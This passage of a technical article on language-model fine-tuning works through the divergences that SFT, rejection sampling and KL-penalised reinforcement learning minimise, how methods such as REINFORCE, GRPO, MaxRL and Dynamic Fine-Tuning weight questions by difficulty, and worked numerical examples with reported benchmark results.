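$$L(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_D \log \frac{\pi_D}{\pi_\theta} - \sum_y \pi_D \log \pi_D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi_D)$$

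The last term, $H(\pi_D)$, is the entropy of the data, which is zero if the source always gives the same response and grows as its responses become more varied. The entropy doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the loss and the forward KL have the same gradient and are minimised by the same parameters. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this identity when comparing SFT with reinforcement learning.

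In the four-answer example, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20. If three quarters of the demonstrations answer A and a quarter answer B, the loss is 1.48, using natural logarithms. Of this, 0.92 is KL divergence, which training can remove, and 0.56 is the entropy of the demonstrations, which it can't.

Dividing each response's loss by its length makes the loss proportional to the forward KL from a different target distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_D(y \mid x)/|y|$. Short responses are more common in this target than in the data.

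### One response per prompt

"Data distribution" can mean everything the annotators might have written or the dataset itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the second meaning and describe supervised training as minimising a divergence from the empirical distribution of the training set.

The difference matters when a dataset has only one response per prompt. The empirical distribution then gives that response a probability of 1, its entropy is zero, and the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss reaches zero only if the model produces the recorded response with certainty, so minimising it exactly means memorising the recorded responses.

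Suppose three in four annotators would write "0.5" and one in four would write "½", and the dataset contains a "½". A model that matches the annotators has a loss of 1.39 on this example and an average loss of 0.56 on new answers from the same annotators. A model that has memorised the example has a loss of zero on it, but an infinite average loss on new answers, because it gives "0.5" no probability.

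SFT is useful because training usually stops well short of the exact minimum and because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts. If a dataset contains many similar questions, some answered with decimals and some with fractions, a network that hasn't memorised the individual questions will tend to produce each form about as often as the annotators do.

### SFT compares model and data only after prefixes from the data

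The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_D/\pi_\theta$ is a sum over tokens. Averaging each term first over the next token and then over the text before it gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_D}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

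Each term compares the two next-token distributions after a prefix $y_{<t}$ taken from the data. Suppose every demonstration begins with "Let", while the model begins with "Let" 90% of the time and with "Hmm" 10% of the time. The first token adds $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105, to the divergence. The later terms cover only continuations of "Let", so the loss is the same whether the model continues "Hmm" with a good solution or with nonsense. Training changes the continuations of "Hmm" through the shared parameters, but the loss doesn't measure whether they improve, and errors can build up in them when the model generates its own text.

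The reverse KL splits up in the same way, with prefixes drawn from the model. It therefore covers the partial texts the model writes, but it needs a target defined for those texts. A reward function can supply one, but a fixed set of demonstrations usually cannot.

### Rejection sampling

Let $\pi^+$ be a model's distribution restricted to its correct responses, so that $\pi^+(y) = \pi(y)/p$ if $y$ is correct and 0 otherwise, where $p$ is the pass rate. The forward KL from $\pi^+$ to the model is

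$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi^+(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)/p}{\pi(y)} = -\log p$$

The ratio is $1/p$ for every correct response, so the divergence depends only on the pass rate. In the example, the restricted distribution is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) and the divergence is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. A pass rate of 1% would give 4.6.

One-off rejection sampling keeps as its target $\pi_0^+$, the initial model's distribution restricted to correct responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples from the initial model, filtered by a checker, minimises the forward KL to this distribution. In practice the target is again an empirical distribution, which leaves out any correct response that was not sampled.

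With online rejection sampling, the target changes along with the model, and the divergence always equals $-\log p$. Although the program treats the accepted responses as fixed data, its average update, $\nabla p / p$, is exactly the gradient of $\log p$. Davis and Recht say that minimising $-\log p$ is generally not maximum likelihood in the usual sense. The objective is like that of a classification problem where several labels count as correct, and it reduces to the SFT loss when a question has only one correct response. Any distribution that produces only correct responses minimises it, whatever the proportions of A and B.

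### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty to the expected reward to keep the model close to the initial model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Writing out the divergence and taking out the factor $-\beta$ gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \frac{R(y)}{\beta} \right) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

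The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$ produces a distribution, $\pi^*_\beta(y) = \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$. In terms of this distribution,

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to $\pi^*_\beta$. If the model can represent $\pi^*_\beta$, then $\pi^*_\beta$ is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the initial model as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*_\beta$ as the posterior. The table gives $\pi^*_\beta$ for the four-answer example, with a reward of 1 for A and B.

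| Penalty $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (initial model) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ratio of A to B stays at three to one throughout, because both earn the same reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the restricted distribution that one-off rejection sampling uses. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence to the initial model. In the example its divergence is 0.92, compared with 1.20 for always answering A and 2.30 for always answering B.

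He also points out that $\beta$ is hard to interpret on its own. A target pass rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the initial pass rate is 10%, and 0.45 if it is 50%. With rewards of 0 and 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, even a question that the initial model answers correctly once in a million attempts has a target pass rate above 99.99%. At that strength the penalty hardly limits the target's pass rate, and it mainly fixes the proportions among the correct responses.

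In the weighted formula, the penalty changes the weight of a response to $R - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, so a response loses weight as training makes it more probable. (*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* notes that the derivative of the logarithm itself averages to zero.) At the target for $\beta = 1$, all four answers have a weight of 0.52. The baseline identity shows that a constant weight has no effect on average, so training stops there.

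The penalty in *DeepSeekMath* differs slightly from this. It weights $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ by $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$, which averages to $\beta \sum \pi_{\text{ref}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples. This is an SFT gradient towards the reference model, so the term penalises the forward KL from the reference to the model. With $\beta = 1$ and unnormalised rewards, the optimum in the example is (0.47, 0.16, 0.25, 0.12), close to the reverse-KL target.

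Rejection sampling can also target $\pi^*_\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that if a program accepts each response with probability $e^{(R - R_{\max})/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the accepted responses are exact samples from $\pi^*_\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the program would keep every correct answer and 37% of the wrong ones. The paper applies this to image generation, but the result holds for any model that can produce samples. SFT on the accepted responses then minimises the forward KL to $\pi^*_\beta$, whereas penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to the same target.

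### Training without a penalty

Recent work on checkable tasks often sets $\beta$ to zero, as Kruszewski and colleagues do by default in their experiments. The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is then undefined, and so is the target. The limiting distribution $\pi_0^+$ can't replace the target, because a softmax model always gives wrong responses some probability, and any such probability makes the reverse KL from the model to $\pi_0^+$ infinite.

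Without a KL penalty, the objective is just the expected reward, which is 1 for every distribution that is always correct. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over these distributions. The claim that reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL therefore needs another argument in this case, and any preference among the correct responses must come from the path training takes.

We can calculate that path for the four-answer example by training the four logits directly, in very small steps along the exact REINFORCE gradient. A's share of the correct answers grows from 75% to 92% when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to 98% when it reaches 99%. In the limit the model answers only A. This happens because the gradient on each correct answer's logit is proportional to that answer's current probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*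 (2026) attributes such a collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. In this example, however, the objective has the same value however probability is split between A and B, and the collapse comes from following its gradient through the softmax.

Online rejection sampling follows the same path as REINFORCE here, so its forward KL does not preserve answer B. One-off rejection sampling does preserve it, because its target is fixed.

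### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

A mode is a response, or a group of similar responses, to which a distribution gives high probability. Researchers call the forward KL mode-covering because it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to responses that are common in the target, so the model has to cover every mode. They call the reverse KL mode-seeking because it becomes very large if the model often produces responses that are rare in the target, while missing a mode increases it only mildly.

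The difference appears when the model can't match the target. Suppose a solution has two steps, each of which uses method X or method Y, and the methods don't mix well. The target gives XX and YY a probability of 0.49 each, and XY and YX 0.01 each. The model is too simple to let the second step depend on the first. The table shows the model's best distribution under each divergence.

| Model minimises | XX | YY | XY | YX | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
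|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

Minimising the forward KL keeps both methods, but half of the solutions mix them. Minimising the reverse KL produces mostly coherent solutions and nearly abandons YY. (An equally good minimum abandons XX.)

If a model's second step can depend on its first, the model can match the target exactly. Both divergences are then zero, so the labels don't predict where training ends. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum of a KL-penalised objective gives every response a positive probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution.

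Dymetman gives a small example in which it can't. Each response has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model samples each token given only the preceding one, so it has no access to the first token when it samples the third. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best model he found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on a single sequence. Minimising the forward KL to the restricted distribution gave a varied model, but raised the pass rate only from 35% to 39%. Large language models are far less limited, and how closely they can match such targets is an empirical question.

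Minimising the reverse KL doesn't always pick out one mode, even when the model is restricted. If the target in the two-step example were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, minimising either divergence would give each of the four solutions a probability of 0.25. The reverse KL picks out one mode here only if the target makes each coherent solution more than about 7.4 times as probable as each mixed one. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar case, in which a single bell curve spread over both parts of a two-curve mixture when it was fitted by reverse KL.

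SFT and reinforcement learning can differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence, which readers may overlook if they rely on the labels alone. Chen and colleagues write the target as $\pi^*$ in both cases, but in their experiments SFT imitates correct responses from a larger model, while the target of penalised reinforcement learning is a reweighted version of the initial model. They also simulate forgetting with mixtures of bell curves and find that the mode-seeking objective can preserve old modes better, contrary to what its name suggests.

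The source of the responses doesn't determine the direction of the KL either. When answers can be checked, rejection sampling supplies samples from the target, taking $1/p$ attempts each on average, although *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls the forward KL intractable because it requires such samples. Weighting each of the current model's responses by $\pi_0^+/\pi_\theta$ also gives an estimate of the forward-KL gradient. If online training has moved the probabilities of A and B to 0.46 and 0.11, these weights are 1.6 and 2.3, so the rarer answer gets the larger weight and the ratio moves back towards three to one.

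Kruszewski and colleagues use weights of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. A parameter moves their objective between the forward and the reverse KL. When the objective was close to the reverse KL, the model proved about as many theorems on a single attempt as models trained by policy gradients. When it was nearer the forward KL, single-attempt accuracy was lower, though still well above that of the initial model, and the model proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each. They attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to the reverse KL within a restricted family of models, but acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of the final optimum from that of the path training takes. The four-answer calculation shows that the path alone can remove correct answers, even when the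 model can represent every distribution.

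## Which questions does each weighting make the model work on?

REINFORCE, online rejection sampling and idealised GRPO differ in how strongly they push on each question, and therefore in how much each question counts in a batch. The increasing functions of the pass rate that Davis and Recht derive show how each method divides its effort. When every answer is either right or wrong, the objective has the form

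$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ h(p_\theta(x)) \right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the pass rate on question $x$, and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the weights.

### From the weights to the objective

Suppose a method gives each correct response the weight $w_+$ and each incorrect one the weight $w_-$. Averaged over the model's own responses to one question, the update is

$$w_+ \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + w_- \sum_{y \text{ incorrect}} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = (w_+ - w_-)\, \nabla p$$

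The probabilities of the correct responses sum to $p$ and those of the incorrect ones to $1-p$, so the second sum is $-\nabla p$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $h(p)$ is $h'(p)\, \nabla p$. The objective is therefore the function whose derivative equals the difference between the two weights.

REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 has a gap of 1, with or without a baseline, so $h(p) = p$. Rejection sampling that averages over the kept answers has a gap of $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. Idealised GRPO has a gap of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, the objective would be the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.

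The table gives the multiplier $h'(p)$ for three questions with pass rates of 5%, 50% and 95%.

| Method | $h(p)$ | $h'(p)$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, averaged per question | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO, idealised | $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| GRPO divided by the variance | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | $1/(p(1-p))$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |

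Under REINFORCE, raising the pass rate by one percentage point is worth the same on all three questions. Under $\log p$, it is worth 19 times as much on the hard question as on the easy one. Under GRPO, it is worth the same on the hard and easy questions, and less than half as much on the middle one.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that the arcsine is a variance-stabilising transformation in statistics. When we estimate a pass rate from a fixed number of attempts, the noise in the estimate depends on the pass rate, but the noise in $\arcsin \sqrt{p}$ is about the same at every pass rate. This explains where the function comes from, but it doesn't show that a model learns better by maximising it.

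GRPO's division by the standard deviation also affects how developers can add a KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) shows that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalisation changes the objective. The division rescales the penalty too, so its strength varies from question to question. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, their rewards differ only by their penalties, and normalisation makes these small differences as large as those between right and wrong answers on other questions. The paper therefore adds the penalty after computing the advantages.

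### The size of the push on each question

The size of an update depends on both the multiplier and $\nabla p$, which also changes with the pass rate. If each response is a single token, as in the four-answer example, REINFORCE's pushes on the logits of the correct answers add up to $p(1-p)$. This sum is largest at a pass rate of 50% and close to zero when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Multiplying it by $h'(p)$ gives the total push for each method.

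| Method | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rejection sampling, averaged per question | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| GRPO, idealised | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| GRPO divided by the variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

REINFORCE and GRPO both update the model most on the middle question, though GRPO spreads its updates more evenly across the questions. Rejection sampling updates the model most on the hard question and hardly at all on the easy one.

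The two tables explain why two recent papers seem to disagree about which questions GRPO emphasises. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as emphasising questions with very low or very high pass rates, while *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives it a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at 50%. The first paper's weight multiplies $\nabla p$, and the second's multiplies the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. Since $\nabla p$ is $p(1-p)$ times this difference, both papers describe the same update.

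### Groups of finite size

The multiplier of 20 in the first table applies only if the program always finds a correct answer to train on. Davis and Recht describe a procedure that guarantees this by sampling until it has a set number of correct answers. At a pass rate of 5%, each correct answer takes 20 attempts on average.

Programs more often draw a fixed number of responses $M$ and skip the question if none is correct, which scales the average update by $1-(1-p)^M$, as Song and colleagues calculated. The multiplier is then

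$$h'_M(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

With eight responses, the multiplier at a pass rate of 5% is 6.7, instead of the ideal 20. With 64 responses it is 19. At pass rates of 50% and 95%, eight responses give nearly the ideal values. The multiplier can't exceed the number of responses, $M$, so small groups limit how much extra weight the hardest questions can receive.

GRPO's multipliers also change when groups are finite. With eight responses per question, Davis and Recht's general formula gives multipliers of about 2.5, 1.9 and 2.5 for the three questions, compared with 4.6, 2 and 4.6 in the idealised case. As the pass rate approaches zero, the multiplier approaches $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. GRPO with groups of this size is therefore closer to REINFORCE than idealised GRPO is.

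### Keeping every correct response

The $\log p$ objective also depends on averaging the correct responses to each question separately. One-off rejection sampling often puts every correct response into a single dataset instead. Eight attempts at each of the three questions yield on average 0.4, 4 and 7.6 correct responses, so the easy question fills 63% of the dataset and the hard one 3%.

Compared with averaging per question, pooling multiplies each question's weight by its initial pass rate $p_0$. At the first update $p = p_0$, so this cancels the factor $1/p$ and the update has the same average direction as REINFORCE. The methods then diverge because each question's number of examples stays fixed as its pass rate changes. Suppose the hard question's pass rate rises from 5% to 50% while the proportions among its correct answers stay the same. Its multiplier is then $p_0/p$, or 0.1, whereas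 under REINFORCE it would still be 1. The pooled dataset therefore keeps favouring questions that were easy for the initial model, even after others have become easier.

Developers can correct the imbalance by keeping the same number of responses per question, or by dividing each response's weight by the number kept. Neither method helps when none of the sampled responses to a question is correct. With eight attempts per question, this happens to 66% of questions with a 5% pass rate. Sampling only once leaves these questions out of training, but an online method can try them again later.

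### Is there a best objective?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to $h(p) = p$, because a sufficiently expressive model that reaches the global maximum answers every question correctly whichever $h$ it was trained on. They compare this to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss when training a classifier. Both losses have the same best classifier when a straight boundary can separate the data. They expect the best $h$ to vary by task, and acknowledge that the choice of $h$ may affect the course of training.

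Real training stops before every question has a pass rate of 100%, and progress on one question can come at the expense of another. For example, a small model might be able to reach either a pass rate of 50% on each of two questions, or 95% on one and 10% on the other. The average pass rate is higher in the uneven case, 52.5% against 50%, and so is the average of GRPO's objective, 1.67 against 1.57. The average of $\log p$ is higher in the even case, −0.69 against −1.18. The methods would therefore lead to different models, and which one is better depends on what the developer wants.

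### Training on log p deliberately

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for $\log p$ and introduces a method called MaxRL to optimise it. The argument starts from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, so $1-(1-p)^k$ is the question's pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE uses only the first term. Averaging over the correct responses in a group of $N$ uses the first $N$ terms, which sum to $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ times the gradient of $p$. Larger groups therefore bring the objective closer to $\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

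MaxRL is online rejection sampling averaged per question, plus a baseline. In practice, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct, MaxRL gives it a weight of +7 and each of the others −1, while GRPO gives +2.65 and −0.38. The program also drops the baseline term for groups without a correct response, so the series stops one term earlier. With eight responses, this lowers the multiplier at a 5% pass rate from 6.7 to 6.0.

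The same paper compares MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other responses as its baseline. On a million computer-generated mazes, a 3-million-parameter network did better with MaxRL and 4 attempts per maze than with RLOO and 128 attempts. On GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model improved more slowly with MaxRL than with GRPO or RLOO. Those two methods reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, but MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and reached a higher peak.

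Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO on larger models, changing only the rule for weighting questions. They also tested their own method, CurveRL. The table gives average results in percent on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with eight responses per question.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 |
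| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 |

MaxRL gained 0.8 points over GRPO on a single attempt and 5.1 points with 64 attempts. The larger gain at 64 attempts fits the objective, because $\log p$ gives the most weight to questions that the model rarely answers correctly, and a benchmark's pass@64 depends mainly on these. A question with a pass rate of 5% already has a pass@64 of 96%, while one with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@64 of 47%. The single-attempt results are less consistent. GRPO had the highest pass@1 of the three methods on one of the five benchmarks, a 2026 mathematics competition.

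Such results are a stronger reason to use $\log p$ than its connection to maximum likelihood. Sun and colleagues point out that the classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume a fixed data source, while here the data change as the model changes.

### Other ways to weight by difficulty

CurveRL's multiplier depends on how a question's pass rate compares with those of other questions. It is $f(p)/F(p)$, where $F(p)$ is the share of recent questions with a pass rate of at most $p$, and $f(p)$ is the density of questions around $p$. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $F(p) = p$ and $f(p) = 1$, so the multiplier is $1/p$, as for $\log p$. If many questions cluster around some pass rate, those questions get extra weight. Despite their good results, Sun and colleagues agree that no objective is best in general, and think the choice depends on how much the developer cares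 about hard questions.

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) uses the family of multipliers $p^{-\gamma}$ to analyse the drawback of giving hard questions ever more weight. REINFORCE corresponds to $\gamma = 0$ and maximising $\log p$ to $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 2$ and eight responses, the average gradient of the correct responses is multiplied by 4.5 when only one response is correct and by 1 when all eight are. The largest steps are therefore also the noisiest, because each depends on a single correct response. Zheng concludes that the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, the noise and how easily training can change each pass rate. Zheng also warns that a new weighting changes the overall length of the steps, so two methods with the same learning rate may differ in how far they move the model as well as in which questions they emphasise.

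Decugis and colleagues tested a similar family on 25,000 competitive programming problems, with the multiplier $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$ up to a constant. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives REINFORCE's objective, and $\alpha = 2$ gives pass@2. For a 7-billion-parameter model, $\alpha = 2$ improved pass@$k$ by 5% over GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, $\alpha = 1$, which Davis and Recht see no reason to abandon, worked better. Decugis and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems. The two models also started from different pass rates, about 30% and 50%, so size may not be the only reason.

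Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, focuses more on hard problems at first and relaxes that focus as pass rates rise. It reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the smaller model, and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. FADE also increases the penalties on failures late in training, so the gain isn't due to the difficulty weighting alone. On average, the balance between rewards and penalties isn't independent of difficulty, though Decugis and colleagues treat it as if it were. In GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, doubling the negative weights changes the gap between the weights on successes and failures from 1 to $(1-p) + 2p = 1+p$, which shifts effort towards easier questions.

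Developers can also change the mix of questions directly. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO training gave 4.4 percentage points higher accuracy with questions of mixed difficulty than with easy ones (interval 1.1 to 7.9). A set curated by difficulty gave no further benefit. Accuracy was 1.0 point lower than with the mixed set, but the interval (−3.7 to +1.7) includes zero.

These experiments support Davis and Recht's expectation that the best objective depends on the task. They also give developers a reason to use an objective other than $h(p) = p$ in some cases, especially when a small model will make many attempts at each question and a checker can pick a correct one.

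## Is supervised fine-tuning a policy gradient with a badly chosen reward?

Models trained with SFT often generalise less well than models trained with reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute this to how SFT weights its updates. They rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient that includes a factor of one over the demonstration's probability. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels this factor and brought large gains in mathematics. The algebra is correct, but it probably doesn't explain the gains.

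### The SFT gradient as an average over the model's own responses

Let $y^*$ be the demonstration for a prompt $x$. Its log-probability gradient equals a sum over all possible responses in which only $y^*$ counts. Multiplying and dividing each term by the model's probability turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

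The last expression is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, except that each sample is also weighted by $1/\pi_\theta$. Wu and colleagues object that the reward is extremely sparse and that the weight becomes huge when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. They argue that this destabilises training and makes the model overfit to rare exact matches.

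If only the exact demonstration counts as correct, its probability is the pass rate $p$. REINFORCE then maximises $p$, while SFT maximises $\log p$, whose gradient is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$. Wu and colleagues want to remove this factor of $1/p$, whereas *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) adds it on purpose. Both proposals can be sensible, because MaxRL rewards any response with the right answer, while the exact-match reward accepts only one text.

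### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. If $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstration's token $t$ given the tokens before it, the loss for a response is

$$L = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ makes $p_t$ a constant during differentiation. The update for a token therefore follows $p_t \nabla \log p_t = \nabla p_t$, so the method maximises the token's probability instead of its log-probability. Without the operator, minimising $-p_t \log p_t$ would make any token with a probability below $1/e$ (about 0.37) less likely.

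SFT pushes the logit of the demonstrated token up by $1 - p$, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes it up by $p(1-p)$. The table also includes a simpler rule from *Beyond Log Likelihood*, which is to apply SFT but skip tokens with a probability below 0.2.

| Push on the token's logit | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.10$ | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
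| SFT without tokens below 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

SFT makes its largest updates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning makes very small updates on those tokens, and its largest updates are on tokens with a probability of 0.5.

The two losses also have different optima. If three quarters of the demonstrations have "0.5" at some position and a quarter have "½", the SFT loss is lowest when the model matches those proportions. Dynamic Fine-Tuning maximises $0.75\,\pi(\text{0.5}) + 0.25\,\pi(\text{½})$, which is largest when the model always writes "0.5". It therefore sharpens the model towards the most common continuation. Wu and colleagues observed a similar pattern after training, with some tokens of the training set becoming much more probable and others less probable. The least probable tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation,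 such as "the", "let" and commas, for which a writer often has several alternatives.

### Results in mathematics and programming

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 responses per problem at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

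| Model | Before training | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

SFT could lower accuracy on the hardest problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.7% on the 2024 AIME competition before fine-tuning, 2.5% after SFT and 8.6% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT on general instruction data and 67.7% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

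Wu and colleagues also tried the new loss on a model's own responses. They sampled four solutions to each of 100,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on these averaged 24.0%, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning averaged 35.4%. GRPO with groups of four responses averaged 32.0%.

### The inverse weight never appears in SFT

SFT takes demonstrations from a dataset, so the model doesn't have to sample them. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01. A program that sampled from the model would draw the token once in a hundred attempts on average, pushing its logit by 100 × 0.99 = 99 when it did and by 0 otherwise. The average push would be 0.99, with a standard deviation of about 10. SFT pushes the logit by 0.99 every time. In SFT, a token's push on any single logit can't exceed 1, however improbable the token is.

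The unbounded variance that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes to the inverse weight would arise only in a hypothetical procedure that samples responses from the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as training on a fixed data source with a reward of +1 for every response, which gives the same gradient without an inverse weight. Wu and colleagues call their own policy-gradient reading of SFT a theoretical lens.

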